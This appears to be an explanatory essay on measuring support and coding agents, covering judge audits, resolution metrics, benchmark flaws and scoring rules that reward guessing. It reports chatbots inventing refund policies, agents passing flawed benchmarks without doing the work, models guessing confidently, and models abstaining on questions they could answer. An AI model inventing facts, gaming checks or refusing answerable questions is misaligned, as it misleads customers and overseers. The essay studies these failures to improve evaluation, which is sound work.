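*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) draws on two and a half years of work at Meta to show how bad an unaudited judge can be. The agents in the paper talk to customers for merchants, using each merchant's catalog, prices and written procedures.

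Their system assigns each whole conversation to one of seven end states. The examples below apply them to the shop.

| End state | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Full resolution | The customer gets the right answer about returns |
| Partial resolution | The chatbot answers the returns question but not a second one about the warranty |
| Invalid conversation, handled well | Someone sends spam, and the chatbot closes the conversation |
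| Unfinished conversation, handled well | The customer leaves before giving the order number |
| Model failure only | The chatbot has the policy and gives reply A |
| Missing business data only | The shop never supplied a policy on opened headphones |
| Both | The policy is missing, and the chatbot invents one |

The split between model failure and missing business data determines who has to act. Meta can improve the model, but only the merchant can supply a missing fact. Two main metrics follow from the split. The model success rate is the share of conversations without a model failure, and the knowledge coverage rate is the share without missing data. (Resolution rates in customer support raise further problems, discussed in the next section.)

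A separate judge answers each narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent invented a fact or followed the merchant's procedure. Fixed rules then combine the answers. A conversation counts as a model failure if any relevant judge finds a fault.

One panel of judges had helped human reviewers in production for over a year before Meta first audited its combined verdicts against independently reviewed labels. The panel's NDR for model failures was −0.022, meaning it detected them no better than chance, although the metrics for its individual components had all looked acceptable. Luo and Gao write that the human reviewers had been "carrying it". They do not trace the errors to particular judges, but the rule for combining verdicts could account for some of them. If eight independent judges each raise a false alarm in 5% of sound conversations, at least one will do so in 34% of them.

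Later audits gave better results, as Meta revised the judges, the labeling guidelines and the training of reviewers.

| Audit | NDR, model failures | NDR, missing business data |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Final | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human reviewers, final audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

At the first audit, the team could have halved model failures without visibly changing the metric. By the final audit, a true change of 10 points would appear in the metric as 5.5 points. The judges had also become better than the human reviewers at spotting missing data, perhaps because software is good at searching a merchant's documents systematically. People were still slightly better at spotting model failures, but without confidence intervals it is impossible to tell whether either difference is real.

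Luo and Gao also compared judges alone, people alone and a combined process. In the combined process, a judge and a person label each conversation independently. If they disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides. The table shows how well each method recognized completed tasks.

| Agent and method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, judge | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
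| Agent A, person | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
| Agent A, combined | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent B, judge | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| Agent B, person | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% |
| Agent B, combined | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% |

The combined process did best on every measure for both agents. The percentages for agent A imply that about a third of the conversations contained a completed task, so answering "not completed" every time would have been 67% accurate, almost the same as the human reviewers. The NDRs implied by these figures are about 0.40 for the judge, 0.38 for the person and 0.62 for the combination. Some of that gain presumably comes from the extra human review of disputed cases. If the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake, the conversation gets no second review unless it is in the audit sample.

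Meta also tracked one agent in one region continuously. Over four and a half months, the judge's NDR for model failures rose by 0.55, and the human reviewers improved by 0.11 to 0.16 on the four qualities measured. Over the next ten weeks, only the judge's NDR for missing data changed by more than 0.05. It fell by 0.07, about two-fifths of its earlier gain. After that, the human labels always agreed with the audit labels. Luo and Gao treat this as a measurement failure rather than perfect reviewing, and say that nobody should report a human NDR from that point on.

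These results all come from one company that studied its own system without a comparison group. Guidelines, judges, reviewer training and the selection of audited conversations changed over the same months, so it's unclear which change helped, or how much of the rise came from changes in the audits. The first audit is still a strong warning, because the company had believed for over a year that a judge with an NDR near zero was working.

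### Errors and changing criteria among reviewers

Each of these calculations relies on human labels, and reviewers make mistakes too. At Meta, investigations into poor results raised the share of missing-data cases that reviewers caught on one product from 24% to 81%. Meta also reassigned reviewers more than 70 times based on regular tests with known answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating chatbot answers relied on surface cues such as length and number of references, which can also sway judge models.

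Criteria drift, the change in standards that comes from reading outputs, affects labels too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term in a study of nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark outputs good or bad, and then picks the automatic checks that best match those marks. Most participants worked on a prompt that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

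While grading, some participants added criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they had not expected, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

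One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks. This makes the labels look more reliable but less accurate as a record of what the person thinks. Several participants also doubted their own grades on qualities that software can measure better, such as word count. The study was small, each session lasted about an hour, and no participant graded their own product. People who know their product well might start with firmer criteria. But *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) also found that standards shifted among people who rated research ideas in two separate waves.

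If the shop's reviewers accept reply C at first and later decide that it is an unnecessary delay, a judge tested on the early labels will seem too strict, while one tested on the late labels may seem fine. The team can avoid this by rechecking old labels whenever the rules change. *AI Evals* suggests having several reviewers label the same examples independently, discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rule that caused them, and relabel the affected examples. For small companies, it recommends a single expert, which removes disagreements between reviewers but makes that expert's mistakes harder to notice. Nubank had three analysts label every case, took the majority verdict, and kept their written reasons.

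Random mistakes in the labels make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose 10% of the shop's labels are wrong, at the same rate for good and bad replies, and these mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. A judge with a true NDR of 0.5 would then appear to have an NDR of about 0.37. If the reviewers and the judge make the same mistakes, the judge looks better than it is. A reviewer who has not read the returns policy may accept reply A for the same reason as the judge, and the audit will record the judge's verdict as correct.

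## Task success: completion, resolution and acceptance

Task success metrics record what happened after the chatbot replied, such as whether the customer needed a person, whether the refund went through, or whether a programmer kept the code. These outcomes are closer to what a business pays for than a judge model's or human reviewer's grade of the reply. A shop installs a chatbot so that customers can solve their problems without taking up staff time, and it gains little from a well-graded reply if the customer phones anyway.

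Teams rarely see whether a task succeeded, so they infer it from a conversation that ended, a customer who stopped replying, or a click on a button. Two companies can therefore both report that their chatbot "resolves" 70% of requests and mean different things.

### Six meanings of success

Containment is the share of conversations that end without a human agent joining. The software logs every handover, so containment is very easy to compute. It includes conversations where the customer gave up as well as those where the customer got what they needed.

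Deflection is the number of requests that staff no longer have to handle because of the chatbot. Measuring it requires comparing the staff's workload with what it would have been without the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot handles 700 chats a week without passing them to staff, but the staff's workload falls by only 400 requests because the chat window also attracts questions that people used to answer for themselves. Deflection is then 400, but a team that skips the comparison will report 700.

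A confirmed resolution is a conversation in which the customer says the problem is solved. An assumed resolution is one in which the company counts the problem as solved because the customer did not write again or ask for a human agent within a set time.

To check the end state, the team compares the company's records with what they should contain after the task. If the customer was due a refund, the team looks for it in the payment database. Acceptance means the user kept what the model produced, as when a programmer keeps suggested code. This measure suits products that write drafts, so the last row of the table uses a version of the shop's chatbot that drafts replies for a staff member to send.

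| Metric | Reply A (wrong) | Reply B (correct) | Reply C (handover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Success | Success | Failure |
| Deflection | Success, until the shop refuses the parcel | Success, unless the customer disputes it | Failure |
| Assumed resolution | Success | Success, if the customer doesn't argue | Failure |
| Confirmed resolution | Likely success | Less likely | Failure |
| Checked end state | Depends on what the team checks | Success | Success |
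| Acceptance | Success only if the staff member misses the error | Success | Failure |

On the first three metrics, reply A does as well as reply B or slightly better, at least at first. On confirmed resolution, reply A probably does much better, because people say thank you for good news. Reply C fails all four, even if retrieval found no policy and a handover was the best reply available. A team that keeps tuning its chatbot to raise any of these metrics will make handovers rarer, whether or not the answers become more accurate. Meta's seven end states avoid part of this problem, because an invented fact counts as a model failure even when the customer leaves satisfied.

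Checking the end state is less likely to pass a bad reply, but only if the chatbot can act. After this conversation, the order should have no return label and no refund. If the chatbot can create labels and sends one with reply A, it fails the check. If it can only talk, none of the three replies changes the records, so all three pass.

### Counting silent customers

Suppose the shop's chatbot handles 1,000 chats in a month. Of these, 300 go to staff, 200 end with the customer confirming a fix, and 500 end when the customer stops replying. The shop counts the last two groups as resolved and reports a resolution rate of 70%.

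Some of the silent customers were helped. Others gave up, went to a competitor, or believed a wrong answer. If c is the share of customers who confirmed, s the share who fell silent, and u the fraction of silent customers who were not helped, then

true rate = c + s(1 − u).

If u is 30%, the true rate is 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 55%, so the reported rate is 15 points too high. If the shop doesn't know u, it knows only that the true rate is between 20% and 70%, and even the 20% figure assumes that everyone who confirmed a fix got one.

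The gap can also widen while the reported rate improves. If the shop makes the "talk to a person" button harder to find, and 100 of the 300 customers who used to reach staff now leave without help, the reported rate rises to 80%. The chatbot still solves 55% of the problems.

The shop can estimate u by asking a sample of silent customers whether their problem was solved. If 100 of them answer and 30 say no, the margin of error is about 9 points on u, or 4.5 points on the overall rate. That is precise enough to show that 70% is wrong. But a customer who just received reply A will say everything is fine, so someone also has to check a sample of the silent conversations against the policy.

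### What vendors count and bill

Intercom charges $0.99 per "outcome" for its support agent, Fin. One kind of outcome is a resolution, which can be confirmed, for example when a customer writes "Ok thanks", or assumed, when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence following Fin's last answer. *Fin resolutions*, an earlier version of Intercom's rules, called an assumed resolution "soft".

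Several exclusions make the count stricter than plain containment. A reply to a greeting isn't an answer, so it doesn't count. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer ignored, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period. But Intercom confirms in its FAQ that it charges $0.99 when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer. It suggests setting up rules so that Fin hands over when it detects frustration.

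At this price, the shop's 700 reported resolutions would cost $693, excluding the monthly base fee. Only 550 customers were helped, so the shop would pay $1.26 for each customer helped.

Whether the shop pays for reply C depends on how it has configured Fin. If Fin hands the customer over because of a general escalation rule, the shop pays nothing. If the shop has written a step-by-step procedure for returns that ends in a handover, the same handover is a "procedure handoff", which also counts as an outcome and costs $0.99. A procedure handoff does not raise Fin's resolution rate, so the number of outcomes on an invoice can differ from the number of resolutions on a dashboard.

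A conversation can also count as resolved after an employee steps in. Intercom still charges for a resolution if Fin has answered and the customer has not asked for more help. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's community forum, the user bosbeest objected that employees would join a chat only to solve the customer's problem. Intercom replied that it had wrongly said at a product event that such conversations would not count.

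Zendesk, another seller of support software, uses a language model to help decide which conversations count as resolved. According to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a chat with its standard messaging agent counts after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation finds that the agent's response was relevant and the conversation ended in one of several ways, such as positive feedback. For its advanced agents, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the customer's request was satisfactorily resolved. A conversation escalated to a person does not count as resolved.

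This filter should remove many of the customers who left because the chatbot misunderstood them. It is much less likely to remove reply A, which is relevant, direct and apparently final, because a model that reads only the conversation can't check the reply against the shop's policy. Zendesk doesn't mention this evaluation for some of its other channels. In its older web widget, clicking one suggested article is enough.

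Timing also favors reply A. By default, Zendesk evaluates chats with its advanced messaging agents two hours after the first message, but the customer with the headphones will learn that the answer was wrong only when the shop refuses the parcel, perhaps a week or two later. If that customer then phones or writes from another device, Zendesk treats the contact as a separate interaction. Intercom's deduction applies only to the same conversation. Both systems can therefore count reply A as a resolution permanently.

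Charging per resolution gives the vendor a reason to solve problems, but also a reason to avoid handing users over to human staff and to count a user's silence as a resolution. Salesforce avoided the last two incentives when it launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whatever the result. Its customers paid the same for replies A, B and C, so the price didn't depend on quality.

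### Self-service and satisfaction at Nubank

Nubank measures both automation and customer satisfaction, and Gupta and colleagues report both for five of its support agents. The self-service rate is the share of support needs that automated channels resolve without escalation to a person. The paper describes no separate check that the problem was solved. The transactional net promoter score (tNPS) comes from a survey that asks customers, right after the conversation, how likely they are to recommend the service. It is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it runs from −100 to 100.

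Gupta and colleagues warn that a team can usually raise tNPS by accepting a lower self-service rate. Suppose 70 of every 100 customers bring easy problems and give the agent a tNPS of 60, while 30 bring hard ones and give it −20. The overall score is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−20) = 36. If the agent transfers every hard case to staff, its score rises to 60 and its self-service rate can't exceed 70%, although its answers are no better. A gain in one metric is convincing only if the other hasn't fallen.

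In Nubank's A/B tests, satisfaction rose for all five agents and self-service rose for four.

| Agent, closest to human scores first | Change in self-service rate (points) | Change in tNPS (points) | Gap between AI and human tNPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | 1.1 below |
| Product explainer | −1.5 | +12.3 | 6.2 below |
| Credit limit | +7.5 | +4.5 | 7.1 below |
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | 10 below |
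| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | 23.6 below |

Gupta and colleagues attribute the one fall in self-service to temporary failures in language model requests. The large gains for card delivery are relative to a basic agent that could only search help pages or transfer the customer. Later versions could look up a delivery and order a replacement card, so much of the improvement probably came from these new abilities rather than from better wording.

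The last column may make the AI look better than it is relative to the human experts. Nubank's agents transfer conversations they can't handle, so the experts' scores probably include more difficult cases and more customers who were already annoyed.

Nubank also compared its judges' scores with live results. Among the card delivery versions, the two with the largest drops in judged failures, about 20 to 25 points, gained about 37 points of tNPS, while a version with almost no offline improvement gained almost nothing. The pattern is less clear across agents. The debt agent gained 40 points of tNPS although its judged failures fell by only 3.5 points. The credit limit agent gained 4.5 points of tNPS, with a 15-point drop in failures to use the customer's account details and an 11-point drop in empathy failures. The offline scores may help rank versions of one agent without showing how much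 customers will notice.

#### Testing with simulated customers

Nubank later added a stage of simulated conversations between offline scoring and live tests, described in *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026). Language models play customers and hold whole conversations with a new version of the agent. When the agent calls a tool, the simulator makes up a plausible result. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and no real customer sees the failures.

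Because the tools are simulated, this stage can't show that a replacement card was ordered in Nubank's real systems. The simulated customers also write too much, with only 22% writing 50 words or fewer over a whole chat, compared with 89% of real customers. Across four versions of the card delivery agent, simulated and live scores had a correlation of 0.74, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high. With only four points, that could easily be chance, although the same versions scored best and worst in both.

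For the card management agent, the offline judge checked only whether a transfer to a person had been unnecessary. The chosen version had the lowest rate of unnecessary transfers, at 16.0%, compared with 22.4% for the first version. This check would flag reply C if the policy was available, but it would not flag an agent that gave reply A when it should have called a colleague. In the live test, tNPS rose by 36.69 points and self-service by 4.90 points, so customers do not seem to have felt trapped.

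A second live test is harder to interpret. Nubank replaced the language model behind the agent with Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. The self-service rate rose by 8.82 points, to the highest level Nubank had seen, while tNPS changed by −1.21 points, with a 95% interval from −3.97 to 1.55. Given the trade-off between the two, a large rise in self-service with steady satisfaction is a good result, but it isn't evidence that the new model's answers were as accurate as the old one's. In the earlier simulations, the new model had failed a check on information retrieval in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the old one. Nubank reduced these failures by changing the prompt, but neither live metric is well suited to detecting any that remained, because a customer who believes a wrong delivery date has no reason to ask for a person or give a low score.

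### Klarna's change of course

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, that satisfaction with the assistant was on par with that for human agents, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

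Although Klarna kept the assistant, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company was recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a person. He said the company had given too much weight to cost when organizing the work, which had lowered quality.

Most of the 2024 figures measured volume and speed, and a fast wrong answer improves both. The fall in repeat inquiries was better evidence, since a customer whose problem persists often writes again. But some customers leave instead, and an assistant that makes people less willing to contact the company also reduces repeat inquiries. The public record doesn't show which of these figures, if any, misled Klarna. The satisfaction figure was an average from an early period. Quality may have changed later, or it may have been poor only in complicated cases, which an average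 can hide.

### Two invented policies

Two widely reported cases resemble reply A closely enough to ask how each metric would have scored them, which is a separate question from what the companies measured.

In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that people who had already traveled because of a death in the family could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the difference, and was refused. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot's statement and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no details about the technology, so it is unclear whether the chatbot used a language model.

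The conversation would have counted as contained and, if Moffatt then left the chat, as an assumed resolution. It could well have counted as a confirmed resolution, because the answer was clear and welcome. The booking system would have shown valid tickets, correctly paid for. The only error was in what Moffatt believed about a later refund, and finding it would have required comparing the answer with the written policy.

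In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to the company, and a support bot signing itself "Sam" replied that this was expected because a subscription covered only one device, though Cursor had no such policy. Other users read about the reply online and said they were canceling. A co-founder apologized publicly and said a technical problem had caused the logouts.

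That email exchange would also have counted as contained, and as an assumed resolution if the user complained on a public forum instead of writing back. The user would have been unlikely to confirm a resolution, since the answer was bad news. An end-state check of the login system would have caught the failure whatever the bot had written, because the user wanted to stay logged in on two machines and still couldn't. Cancellations would also have shown up in the company's sales figures, but too late to prevent the damage and without pointing to the email that started it.

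### How end-state checks go wrong

Checking the records is the best protection against an agent that claims to have done something it hasn't, but a reliable check is hard to write. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks that automatically score whether agents completed a task. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, which requires that passing the check indicates success at the task. Seven also had flaws in task validity, which requires that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure.

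Their clearest example is τ-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an agent for help with flights or purchases. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the correct end state is an unchanged database. An agent that returned empty responses also left the database unchanged, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The returns question is the same kind of task, so the shop has to check the message as well as the records to distinguish reply B from reply A or from no reply.

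Other checks failed for different reasons. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. On KernelBench, which evaluates low-level code for graphics processors, the automatic tests tried too few kinds of input, which inflated the share of programs marked correct by 31 percentage points. KernelBench also left the correct answers in memory between tests, so an agent could read them instead of computing them.

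Zhu and colleagues turned these findings into a checklist, and several items apply to the shop. The check has to accept every correct end state, for example a refund to the customer's card or as store credit if the policy allows both. It also has to cover records that should not have changed, because otherwise an agent that refunds the right order but cancels another one will pass. The team should reset the test database before each case, since a refund left over from the previous run would make the next run look successful. The expected state should be complicated enough that an agent can't reach it with a trivial change.

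Running an agent that does nothing through the whole test set takes a few minutes and shows what score an agent can get without doing any work. If it passes 38% of the cases, a score of 50% is much less impressive than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking closely at odd results, such as an agent that fails the easy cases but passes the hard ones, because these often point to a faulty test.

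### Code that passes, code that users keep and code that maintainers merge

Programming has the most developed success checks, because a computer can run the output. Even there, passing the tests, acceptance by the user and acceptance by the project's maintainers are three different standards.

Suppose an engineer at the shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that lets customers start a return on day 31. The agent corrects the check in the website's returns form, and the form's tests pass. The engineer tries the website, sees that it works and keeps the change. But the shop's mobile app separately contains the same faulty check, and a colleague who maintains the code would refuse to merge the fix until the agent corrected both.

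Tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported bugs in open-source projects. On 5.2% of its tasks, agents had passed the tests with incorrect fixes, which put 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard in the wrong order. Acceptance adds a person's judgment, but that person often decides quickly, wants the code to work and may not know the rest of the project. Acceptance is also a poor guide to what happens next, because a developer may accept a suggestion as a starting point and rewrite most of it within the hour.

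Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to measure the third standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what they would require before merging a change. Some requirements are blockers, which would stop a merge, and others are only signs of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, while one that passes them all gets a weighted score for the items it satisfies.

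The requirements cover more than whether the program works. A scope check rejects changes to unrelated files. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. In one task, the agent had to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The result on screen was identical, so an ordinary test would pass, but the code failed the maintainers' requirements because the warning would be split if someone later changed where the function sends its text.

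The newer version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. When Cognition published the results in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. The share of mergeable solutions is at least as high as this score and probably higher, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style.

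The stricter standard also separated models that had scored similarly. Eight models that scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the previous version ranged from 17.7% to 45.5% on the new one. Part of the wider spread is due to larger tasks rather than stricter grading, since the new version's reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

FrontierCode may be stricter than real maintainers. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the project's own change, partly because Cognition's reviewers found overlooked problems in the original. Language models also grade some of the quality requirements, and these grades have the same weaknesses as other judgments by language models. A company that wants to know whether its own maintainers would merge an agent's code can count how often they do and measure how much they change the code first.

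### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate averages over attempts, while a customer usually makes only one. Two measures describe the range. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is called pass^k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, and a 66% chance of succeeding in all four. The first figure matters to a programmer who can run an agent several times and keep the best result, while the second matters to a shop, because its customers each see only one attempt.

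*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested how consistently models answer 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant in a group, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

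These numbers don't transfer directly to a support chatbot. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong in earlier trials, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Each question also needs only one reply. An agent that has to complete ten steps, each with a 97% chance of success, finishes 74% of its tasks if the errors are independent.

A chatbot that averages 97% may always fail on the same 3% of questions, which the team can find with one run of a good test set and fix. Or it may fail on every question 3% of the time, so that each run turns up different errors. To tell the two apart, the shop could write the returns question in four ways, for instance with "six weeks ago" or a purchase date in place of "40 days ago", run each version four times, and count the case as passed only if all 16 replies are correct.

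## Why confident wrong answers score well

A confident error is a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt. Reply A, "Yes, items may be returned within 60 days of purchase", is one because it doesn't suggest that the customer should check. Many metrics score such an answer at least as high as an admission of ignorance. Judge models often mark down hedged answers, and several task success metrics count a handover like reply C as a failure.

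Confident wrong answers score well partly because scoring rules usually give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that this rewards guessing, and a version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), added experiments. The other reason is that people tend to take confident wording as a sign of accuracy.

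### Internal probability and wording

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was a 70% chance of rain. For a language model, researchers often sort N answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in group m, conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence, and acc(Bₘ) is the share that are right. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

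A model can have a low calibration error and still make many mistakes. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

The confidence in this formula can be a probability inside the model or how certain its wording sounds, and the two often differ. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. For a short answer, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true". The customer sees only the wording. The shop's chatbot could assign a 55% probability to a 60-day window and still write reply A, which sounds certain. Its wording might therefore be badly overconfident even if its internal probability is well calibrated.

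### The argument that guessing always wins

A student who loses nothing for a wrong answer should never leave a blank on an exam. Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, with four premises:

1. A right answer earns 1 point.
2. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0.
3. At least one possible answer has some chance p of being right, however small.
4. Developers choose models and training methods by their scores.

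If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0, a guess with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p. "I don't know" also earns 0, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever p is above 0, and developers who select models for this score end up with models that guess.

Most well-known benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten and found that nine gave none. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but a 5 or 6 for one with factual errors. A guess also has some chance of being right. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being a stranger's birthday.

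The premise about developers is the weakest, because they also consider cost, safety and complaints. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show both the incentive and its limits.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower score came from declining to answer more often, not from a lack of knowledge. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite that lower score, which shows that accuracy scores put pressure on developers but don't determine all their decisions.

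The same pressure can discourage developers from adopting a fix. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. The net score in this table is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Net score without check | Net score with check |
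|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14% but lowered accuracy by 7 points. A team that tracked only accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models.

The guessing argument explains why confident errors survive. Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of many of them to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone. A shop's returns policy is just as arbitrary. The chatbot can look it up, but when retrieval finds nothing,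 an accuracy score still rewards a guess.

### Making wrong answers cost something

The repair is to subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above 0 only when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the team sets L = t/(1 − t). The expected score then simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t).

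| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | Expected score if 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right should decline and one with an 80% chance should answer. (The 2025 paper lists the cost as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as the *Nature* version does.)

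A test can also apply the same rule by giving t points for "I don't know" and none for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instead gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so at a threshold of 0.85 a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. All three versions rank systems identically for a given threshold.

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want benchmark makers to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and hold back when there is one. They want this done on the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate test of made-up facts is easy to ignore. In their experiment, when the prompt stated the scoring rule, the four models scored higher with a consistency check than without one at every penalty tested.

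### Objections to the penalty

#### Users want answers

People who rate answers dislike refusals. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of people marked errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group rated the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings more than any other kind of error, and far more than getting facts wrong.

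That shows what raters reward, which isn't necessarily what serves them. But declining to answer does have a real cost, and the scoring rule can include it. If "I don't know" loses d points, answering pays when

p > (L − d)/(1 + L).

With L = 3 and d = 0.5, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%. A shop whose customers hate handovers can therefore have its chatbot answer more often while still penalizing errors.

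#### Models may refuse too much

Good evidence supports this objection. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested three training stages of each of four small open models. When the prompt stated the scoring rule with a threshold of t = 0.75, the models declined to answer 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the explicit option to abstain but hardly at all to the threshold.

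When the prompt required an answer, the same models were right on 35% to 61% of questions, so they had withheld many correct answers. A penalized score alone can't show this. A chatbot that never answers scores 0, and with only the scoring rule in the prompt, all 12 of Moon's model versions scored below 0 at t = 0.75.

Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Not knowing their own accuracy can't explain that result, because the prompt gave them that probability.

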